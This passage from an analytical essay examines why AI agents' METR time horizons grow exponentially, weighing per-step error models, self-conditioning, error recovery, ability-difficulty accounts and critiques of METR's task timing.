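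Whether the same bonus applies to the error rate per step depends on why κ is below 1. One possibility is that every step is equally likely to fail, but the number of steps grows more slowly than human time. If the number of steps rises as the 0.7 power of task length, a task that takes a person twice as long has only 62% more steps. Premise 1 is then false as stated, and halving the error rate per step multiplies the horizon by 2.7, in line with the rule.

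If κ is low because tasks differ in difficulty, halving the hazard rate on every task only doubles the 50% horizon. For the agent with half-lives of 20 minutes and 3 hours, both half-lives double, and the horizon rises from 50 minutes to 100. Success on 50-minute tasks rises from 50% to 66%, so the cumulative hazard at that length falls only 1.7-fold. The rule for fixed lengths still roughly holds, but the horizon's doubling time equals the halving time of the underlying error, as in the original derivation. Success curves alone cannot distinguish these cases, because they do not show how the hazard changes within a task.

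### When the shape changes

If κ changes over time, horizons at different success rates grow at different speeds. Suppose the 50% horizon grows eightfold in 21 months, doubling every seven months, while κ falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The 80% horizon starts at 24% of the 50% horizon and ends at 15%. It therefore grows only fivefold, doubling about every nine months. The 99% horizon grows by 37% over the 21 months.

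If κ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 instead, the 80% horizon grows almost 13-fold, doubling every 5.7 months, and the 99% horizon grows 47-fold. A developer who mostly eliminated careless failures on short tasks would produce this kind of change. The headline 50% horizon would reflect little of the improvement.

The shape seems to have been fairly stable so far. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% and 50% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, as they would if the shape were stable, and Ord saw little change in the fitted values of κ.

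Estimates of κ for single models are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had an outstanding 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord was confident that its κ would be low, like that of people. Instead, the estimate was close to those of other agents. This puzzled him, and he suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy.

### A worked example from OpenAI

The earlier calculation of a 7.6-month halving time for research work inside OpenAI used success rates at one task length and assumed a κ of 1. The figures come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives success rates for tasks twice as long, which allow a fuller calculation.

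The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. Each doubling time is κ times the halving time of the cumulative hazard.

| Task length | Success in March | Success in October | Doubling time, κ = 1 | Doubling time, κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 7.6 months | 5.3 months |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 7.3 months | 5.1 months |

The two bands also give an estimate of κ from OpenAI's own data. In October the cumulative hazard was 0.78 for the shorter band and 1.05 for the longer one. Doubling the length raised the hazard by only 35%, which implies κ ≈ 0.43. The March figures give 0.47. At κ = 0.45, the doubling time is about 3.4 months.

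A cruder comparison that assumes no particular curve gives nearly the same answer. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long, so the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. If the cumulative hazard on the longer tasks fell at a steady rate, success on those tasks passed 23% after about three and a half months.

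That is close to METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. On this reading, progress has been no slower on OpenAI's internal work than on METR's tasks, and the apparent difference came from assuming a constant hazard. The absolute horizons are still far apart. Agents succeed on fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's work, so their 50% horizon there is at most a few hours.

The estimate of 3.4 months depends on a very flat curve of success against task length, though, and how researchers delegate could flatten it artificially. If they give agents only the long tasks that look suitable, success on long tasks will look too high, κ too low and growth too fast. Errors in the estimated task lengths would have the same effect.

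OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. In a workload made up of only those two jobs, increasing monitoring's share from a quarter to half would raise average success from 38.5% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. A shift towards harder work would lower the average.

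The scoring adds further uncertainty. In the September edition, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and that the analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. These data can support a doubling time from about three and a half to seven and a half months, depending mostly on the shape of the curve.

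### Ordinary job tasks

The curve is flatter still for ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT FutureTech study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Each model wrote a single answer of up to 700 words. Workers experienced in the occupation estimated how long the task would take a person and rated the answers, producing more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

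When task length increased tenfold, the logarithm of the odds of success fell by only 0.27, or 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate of 60%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it fell by 1.08, four times as much. METR's average slope for individual models is steeper still, at about 2 per tenfold increase, probably because a single curve fitted to strong and weak models together is flatter.

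Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data reduced its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but in a simulation the typical error had to reach a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Occupation alone doesn't explain it either, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, close to the overall figure. In about half of the job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

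The format of the tasks seems a more likely reason. The prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had no files to edit, no programs to run and nobody to consult. A person might need 20 hours for a task that a model answers in a few hundred words, and most of those hours don't necessarily add points at which the model can fail. Mertens and colleagues suggest something similar in their derivation of the logistic curve. They assume that the number of critical actions rises as a power of task length, so a flat slope means that longer tasks add few actions that depend on one another. Premise 1 of the chain argument would describe such work poorly.

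A doubling time can be misleading on a curve this flat. For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.308 per tenfold increase in length, which is a β of 0.134. The log odds of success rose by 0.411 a year, so the odds of failure halved about every 20 months. Under the growth rule, multiplying 20 months by 0.134 gives a doubling time of 2.7 months, which matches their own estimate.

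That doubling time is shorter than METR's 131 days for models since 2023, although the error was falling much more slowly. With METR's average β of 0.87, a doubling every 131 days requires the odds of failure to halve about every five months. On the office tasks, they took about four times as long to halve. Success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

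The horizons become hard to interpret. On the fitted curve, the 50% horizon is about 30,000 times the 80% horizon. By mid-2025 the 80% horizon was a few minutes, so the implied 50% horizon was more than a thousand hours, far longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey. Mertens and colleagues warn that a tiny upward shift in an almost flat curve produces an extremely short doubling time, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

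Their data do support the requirement that the shape stay fixed over time. The slope was 0.27 for leading models from 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for those from 2025, so newer models improved by about the same amount, in log odds, on short and long tasks. But models with more than 100 billion parameters had a steeper slope than smaller ones, 0.32 against 0.23, because the larger models' advantage was greatest on short tasks. If developers improved models only by making them larger, the shape would change, and horizons at different success rates would no longer grow at the same pace.

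## What do measurements of the steps themselves show?

Experiments that score individual steps contradict the idea of a fixed error rate. In several of them, the error rate rises during a task, jumps after a mistake, and depends on the task's total length. Studies of realistic runs also find that agents fix many of their mistakes, so time horizons can grow even if agents make errors as often as before.

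### A task with nothing to plan and nothing to know

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out plans unreliably. They built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

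Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even though extra knowledge was no help in the task, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size. This supports the scaling account, since it shows that size reduces slips even at something nearly all the models could already do. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes per model family, too few to fit a scaling law.

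The models were almost perfect at each part of a step on its own, whether looking up numbers or adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. They failed at the whole step much more often than they would have if the parts failed independently, in which case its error rate would be roughly the sum of the parts' error rates. Measuring simple operations in isolation can therefore badly underestimate how often a model fails when it has to combine them.

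### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on. The growing length of the conversation might have reduced the models' accuracy, or their earlier mistakes might have led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

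Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no mistakes, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because a text full of mistakes will probably continue with another one.

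Making models larger helped with only one of these problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after a clean history, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the correct answer instead of continuing the pattern. Their reasoning also rarely referred to earlier answers. Deleting older turns helped the models without reasoning. This is possible in this task because the latest total contains all the information needed to continue.

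Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps that models could complete in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the most words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could not add up four words when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, could add up more than 100. The table gives the results for four other reasoning models. The last column shows the constant per-step error rate that would produce each result.

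| Model | Steps completed at 80% success | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These models came out within a few months of each other, but their implied error rates differ by a factor of 18. In the chain argument, that equals more than four doublings of the horizon, or over two years of progress at the seven-month pace. A single artificial task therefore can't provide the error rate the derivation needs.

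Self-conditioning probably affects realistic work too, but the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' descriptions of failed agent runs and looked for agents that repeated or built on earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world).

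### Why the horizon curve can hide a rising hazard

A rising error rate is compatible with the Weibull fits to METR's data, which Ord took to mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Those fits compare different tasks, and Zhao points out that differences in difficulty between tasks can hide a hazard that rises within each one.

The hazard within a task falls if its shape parameter k is less than 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β, given a suitable spread of difficulty. METR's average β of about 0.87 therefore allows a slightly falling hazard, a constant one or a steeply rising one. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, which could easily be mistaken for a strongly falling hazard.

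Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

where Z is the difficulty of that task and s sets the time scale. The probability that two independent runs both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long would also double it. Two successes in a row are therefore exactly as likely as one success on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long, and comparing the two curves reveals k.

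The table applies this to tasks at the 50% horizon of an agent whose β is 0.8. The horizon curve is the same in all three rows.

| Hazard within each task | k | One run is as hard on tasks this much longer | Chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2 times | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times | 43% |

Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if all tasks of this length were equally hard, and 50% of the time if the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others. The more often the two runs agree, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty. Those differences flatten the overall curve, so the hazard within each task must rise more steeply to produce the curve that METR observed.

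### How often repeated runs agree

An agent's runs on the same task have the same result far more often than they would if the runs were independent. METR usually runs each agent six times per task. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of tasks near its horizon, all six runs would have the same result on about 3% of those tasks. In fact, they had the same result on about two thirds, split evenly between tasks GPT-5 always solved and tasks it never solved. Across METR's data as a whole, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, according to a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites.

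A 50% horizon therefore depends more on which tasks an agent can do than on whether it slips. Slips still occur, as GPT-5's mixed results on the remaining third suggest, and even an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six attempts only about half the time. But the results as a whole fit Sourbut's reading of the error rate, as the share of subtasks an agent can't yet do, better than they fit random slips.

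More attempts would probably also fail on the third of tasks that GPT-5 never solved. Progress from one generation to the next therefore depends partly on reducing the number of tasks with an obstacle the agent can't get past. The coverage account explains that reduction more naturally than greater care at each step does.

However, consistent failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks a skill. An agent with the necessary skills can still fail almost every time if the task gives it enough chances to make a mistake.

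### Are the first steps of a long task harder?

To interpret k as describing how the hazard changes during a task, Zhao has to assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. For example, the first hour of an eight-hour task would have to be as hard as a one-hour task made up of the same work. METR's data can't be used to test this, because each task has only one length. Zhao proves that final results usually can't reveal a violation of the assumption, however many results there are, because as long as success falls with task length, one survival curve can generally be drawn through them, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one.

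Zhao therefore built tasks in two lengths and preregistered four experiments, fixing the main tests before collecting the data. The model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies its current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. The short version has 24 steps, and the long version has the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times at each length with reasoning turned on. The last experiment used a different model and doubled both lengths.

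| Experiment | Model | Steps asked for | Drop in success on the shared first steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed, although the work on the first 24 was identical. In the replication, at the recommended sampling setting, Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs that were correct through step 18 when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

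Longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop in success for both models. For Qwen3-8B, they lowered success by 11.5 points although they added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps while keeping the lists the same length made little difference to Qwen3-8B but lowered gpt-oss-20b's success by 11.4 points. Some of gpt-oss-20b's answers on the long version were unreadable and counted as failures, but its total drop would have been at least 22.8 points even if all of these had been correct on the shared steps.

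The experiments also show the hazard rising within individual runs. If it were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the measured chance was on average 50 to 63 percentage points below that square, so the hazard must have risen on at least some problems. Reasoning models may be immune to self-conditioning, but their error rate can still rise during a run.

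The error rate fell back down when Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task. The model was then about as reliable as on any other 24-step task. If agents behave the same way, developers could lengthen horizons without improving the model, by dividing work at points where a program can check the intermediate result.

These results come from two fairly small open models solving arithmetic problems, so they show that the assumption can fail but don't show that it does on agents' tasks. It could easily fail there too if longer tasks begin with more files to read or more requirements to remember.

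### What METR's repeated runs suggest

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to METR's public data, using 33 models on the original tasks and 20 on the enlarged set. In more than 600 combinations of model and analysis settings, no 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. The data therefore give no evidence that hazards decline during a task, but they don't rule it out.

For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates suggest that hazards rise. The median k was about 2.6 on the original tasks and 1.9 on the enlarged set. Runs launched together might fail together because of a shared technical problem, so Zhao also ran an analysis that compared only runs from different batches. It excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models on the original tasks, and for three of the five that had enough data on the enlarged set. But the result is fragile. When Zhao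 used only tasks that people had been timed on, it held for three of five models on the original tasks and none of ten on the enlarged set.

It also depends on several conditions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, the logistic curve must have the right shape, and METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun must not depend on the results. The first steps of a long task must also be no harder than they would be alone. In the arithmetic experiments they were harder, which would make hazards appear to rise more steeply than they do.

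The same growth rule for horizons applies whether later steps are harder or longer tasks make every step harder. In both cases, k describes how quickly a task's total hazard rises with its length, and it replaces κ in the rule. If k is 1.9, the hazard must fall by a factor of 3.7 for the horizon to double. For horizons to double every seven months, the hazard would have to halve about every 3.7 months.

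If the success curve is flat because tasks differ in difficulty, and hazards rise with length on each task, error has to fall faster than horizons grow. A κ of 0.7 had seemed to mean that it could fall more slowly. Horizons still grow exponentially if k stays the same, but there is a faster fall in error to explain.

### Mistakes that agents repair

The derivation counts only unrepaired mistakes, whose rate is m(1 − c), where m is the rate of all mistakes and c is the share repaired. If m stays at 2% while c rises from 50% to 90%, the rate of unrepaired mistakes falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50% horizon grows from about 69 steps to 346. That is 16 months of progress at the seven-month doubling pace, but a researcher who measured only m would find no improvement.

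Agents often recover from errors in runs that succeed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. The agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the run became unrecoverable in 37% of the failed ones.

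The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the decisive error came at a median of step 7. Half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, although the first visible sign of failure typically appeared only around step 16. These early errors could mean that the hazard is highest at the start of a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce many early errors, because agents go wrong quickly on the hard ones.

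The 71% figure doesn't give a value for c, because it leaves out the runs that failed. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to giving one in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line computer use and science, and counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from every path to a solution. After its first such mistake, an agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use.

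The software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes, but failing tests and error messages revealed problems they had missed. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. Recovery therefore depends on the task as well as the model. If both kinds of agents made mistakes at the same rate, recovering from 72% of them rather than 19% would make horizons almost three times as long in software engineering as in computer use.

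Their data also contradict the assumption that steps fail independently. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. The chain argument can allow for this by counting a cluster of related mistakes as one error, which is fatal if the agent never recovers. It is harder to reconcile the argument with the roughly 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no decisive mistake, because it assumes that a run fails at one step.

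Agents could still get much better at recovering from mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted a mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents might therefore achieve much longer time horizons by acting on the evidence they already have, even if they made just as many initial mistakes.

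### Step errors across generations

Nobody appears to have published the evidence the derivation most needs, which is step error rates for successive generations of models on the same realistic tasks. Rahman and colleagues pool results across their models, and the seven models that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested aren't successive generations.

The closest available evidence comes from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which annotated mistakes and repairs in runs by two Claude models on the same set of browser and desktop tasks. The models were released about seven months apart in 2025. The last column divides the number of unrepaired errors by the number of runs.

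| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |

Unrepaired errors per run fell about threefold, a halving time of about 4.4 months. That is almost the same as METR's 131-day doubling time for horizons since 2023, although the halving time was estimated without using horizons. The newer model made about half as many mistakes and repaired more of them. On a logarithmic scale, better recovery accounts for about two fifths of the improvement. Counting errors per run instead of per step is appropriate because the tasks stayed the same, while the number of steps an agent takes can change.

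But two models from one company can't show that the fall is steady, and the close match may be a coincidence. Unrepaired errors also aren't always fatal. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed 60% when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none. The samples also differ slightly, because after quality checks Duan and colleagues kept 304 of 360 runs for the older model and 339 for the newer one.

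In a proper test, researchers would run five or six generations of models on the same tasks with the same tools, and annotators would mark mistakes and repairs without knowing which model produced each run. The tasks would vary in length, so that researchers could predict each model's horizon from its unrepaired errors on the short tasks and check the prediction on the long ones.

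## What else could produce the same exponential?

Time horizons could grow exponentially even if agents never made errors on individual steps. This would happen if the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve rose at a steady rate and the time people need rose exponentially with difficulty. Some of the growth could also come from how METR chooses and times its tasks, from greater spending on each attempt, or from training on tasks that resemble METR's.

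### Ability and difficulty

Designers of exams often give each question a difficulty and each student an ability, and assume that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. This approach, item-response theory, works for agents and tasks too. A common version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where p is the probability of success, θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a sets how sharply success responds to the gap. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

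Now suppose that difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length, so that b = c × ln t, and that ability rises by a fixed amount v each year, so that θ = θ₀ + vT after T years. At the 50% horizon, h, ability equals difficulty:

c × ln h = θ₀ + vT

h = e^(θ₀/c) × e^(vT/c)

The horizon therefore grows exponentially and doubles every (c × ln 2)/v years. This ability-threshold account involves no steps or per-step errors. Putting h back into the first formula gives odds of success of (h/t)^(ac) to 1. This is METR's logistic curve with a slope β of ac, so METR in effect already estimates horizons with an ability model.

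Both assumptions have some support. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a model of this kind to 1,324 scores by 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one exam question. Their method is the basis of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The fit used no information about release dates, training compute or task length, yet the estimated ability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ability also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, with the conversion

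horizon in minutes = e^(3.69θ − 4.58)

The table applies this conversion to four models and compares the results with METR's estimates from January 2026.

| Model | Estimated ability | Horizon from ability | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

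At 0.55 units a year, the conversion gives a doubling time of about four months. Extending the trend from October 2025 gives a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, close to the latest measurement. But METR's 131-day trend gives about 35 hours for the same month, so the close match is evidence of steady growth, not of any particular explanation for it.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated the difficulty of each task from which models solved it, without using human times. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with this difficulty, which explained 81% of its variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks 2.26 times as long. After adding results from other benchmarks, they found a doubling time of about six months. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted ability, difficulty and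 the trend over time together, and got a doubling time of 4.3 months when ability rose linearly. Linear growth was one of four shapes that fitted METR's data equally well, so the data don't establish that ability rises steadily, though it is a reasonable assumption.

This evidence is less damaging to the chain argument than it seems, because the chain argument is also an ability model. Under a constant hazard rate λ, the probability of success is e^(−λt). If we write θ for −ln λ and b for ln t, this becomes

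p = e^(−e^(b − θ))

Success again depends only on the gap between θ and b. If the hazard rate falls by a constant factor each year, ability rises by a constant amount each year. The chain argument therefore also predicts the steady rise that Ho and colleagues found. The two formulas give different success curves, but Zhao proved that a chain can produce the logistic curve if tasks differ suitably in difficulty.

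The accounts disagree about why long tasks are hard. In the chain argument, a long task is hard because it has more places to fail. In the ability-threshold account, a task takes people a long time because it is hard. Finding two inputs that give the same output from a scrambling algorithm fits the ability-threshold account better, since people spend most of the time working out what to do. Adding up a long list of numbers fits the chain argument, since no single addition is hard, yet the models that Sinha and colleagues tested failed once the list was long enough. A defender of the ability-threshold account could assign more difficulty to longer lists, but "difficulty" would then mean only the number of chances to fail.

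The account also has to explain why success falls gradually with task length. If agents never slip, each one solves every task below its ability and none above it, so the gradual fall must come from differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. This variation reproduces METR's average slope of 0.87 only if one standard deviation of difficulty corresponds to about an eightfold difference in length. That is large but not implausible, since Moss found that a sizable share of METR's tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long.

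Nobody knows how much of that spread is real. Moss treated human times as exact, although many were rough estimates. His model gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that he had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated times as differences in difficulty. If he is right, tasks differ less in difficulty than Moss estimated, and random slips must explain more of the gradual fall.

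### Whether equal multiples are equal advances

In the ability-threshold account, the doubling time is (c × ln 2)/v, where c is the rate at which difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length. If c is smaller over some range of lengths, horizons grow faster through that range even though ability improves at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a range of almost four doublings. If difficulty rose a quarter as fast there as elsewhere, an agent's horizon would cross the whole range in about the time that one doubling usually takes.

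They found the flat stretch by replacing METR's straight line between difficulty and log human time with a flexible rising curve shared by all 26 AI models. In predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, both versions of their method beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six models whose horizons METR had put at 2 to 15 minutes. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rose nearly in proportion to log human time. The scale is therefore distorted in one place, which mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era, and is roughly even elsewhere up to the length of METR's longest tasks.

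Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model did not use release dates, so the trend isn't a product of the fitting. They also plotted each AI model's ability directly, choosing a unit and a zero point to match METR's scale. The result was almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and visibly closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's straight line averages over tasks of all lengths, so a local distortion in human time barely affects it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may be measuring ability and reporting it in units of time.

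Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether it is growing exponentially. By the estimates Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. He also points out that the share of METR's tasks that models solve has risen roughly in a straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure.

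The two scales agree because harder tasks take people exponentially longer. Lewis thinks this is a general fact about people. Psychologists commonly find that the logarithm of the time people take to answer questions or finish tests follows a bell curve, and that a difference in ability multiplies the time. A mathematician may need minutes for a problem that would take a beginner weeks of study. If human completion times generally work this way, steadily improving AI models will have exponentially growing horizons whatever their internal mechanism.

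Lewis argues persuasively against the claim that AI is becoming "exponentially more capable", but the chain argument doesn't depend on that claim. It concerns task length, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios, and Lewis accepts that the link between scores and human times is an empirical finding. Task length also has a practical meaning, because employers pay for labour by the hour. The objection is a bigger problem for premise 1, that the number of steps is proportional to task length. If people take ten times as long on a task mainly because it is harder to understand, an agent may not face ten times as many chances to fail.

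Lewis also suggests that the faster growth since 2024 comes from the scale used to measure it. The easiest quarter of METR's original tasks were mostly single actions that take seconds. Most of the rest came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. Models' scores began rising faster at about the time they mastered the single actions. If success depends more sharply on ability for HCAST tasks than for single actions, steady improvement would appear to speed up there. Lewis expects this sharper dependence because an HCAST task resembles a chain of single actions that must all succeed, so a small difference in reliability at each action becomes a large one over the whole task.

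Epoch AI's capabilities index also began rising faster in 2024, but Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around then, and he calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would also fit the data.

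### Which tasks, and whose time

Critics of METR's data argue that the trend reflects an odd selection of tasks and people. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited the people it timed largely through its employees' professional contacts. The original study had only 286 successful human attempts at its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR also paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it offered bonuses for success and speed.

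Such errors change the doubling time only if they grow with task length, and Witkin argues that they do. Nearly everyone takes about a minute to do a one-minute task, but a specialist might finish an eight-hour task far sooner than METR's contractors did. Suppose the specialist needs 48 minutes, and the gap widens evenly on a logarithmic scale between those two lengths. Going from the one-minute task to the eight-hour task would then take about nine doublings on METR's scale but fewer than six on the specialist's, so a seven-month doubling time would become about 11 months. Growth would still be exponential, but the error rate would fall more slowly.

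ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not test for this kind of bias, so it doesn't resolve the objection. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Witkin's argument therefore leaves the speed of growth uncertain but gives no reason to doubt that the growth is exponential.

Models may also have seen some answers in training. Witkin reports that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 task groups in the horizon study that he could match to METR's documentation, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public instructions. A model that remembers a solution doesn't have to work through the steps, so its success is weak evidence of its error rate. Memorization would inflate the measured growth if newer models remember more. The effect seems modest for most models, because leaving out the public tasks changed their horizons little, although Opus 4.6 was an exception.

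### Spending more on each attempt

Agents could also complete longer tasks because developers use more computation on each task, as Ord has argued. A model can reason for longer, try several approaches and keep the best, or work inside software that checks its results.

Repeated attempts are the easiest form of spending to analyze. If an agent has a half-life of one hour and its attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With a perfect checker to pick out any successful attempt, ten attempts raise the 50% horizon from 1 hour to 3.9 hours, a hundred raise it to 7.2 hours and a thousand to 10.5 hours. After the first tenfold increase in spending, each further one adds only about 3.3 hours. Under the constant-hazard model, exponential growth in horizons from repeated attempts would therefore require spending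 to grow much faster than exponentially.

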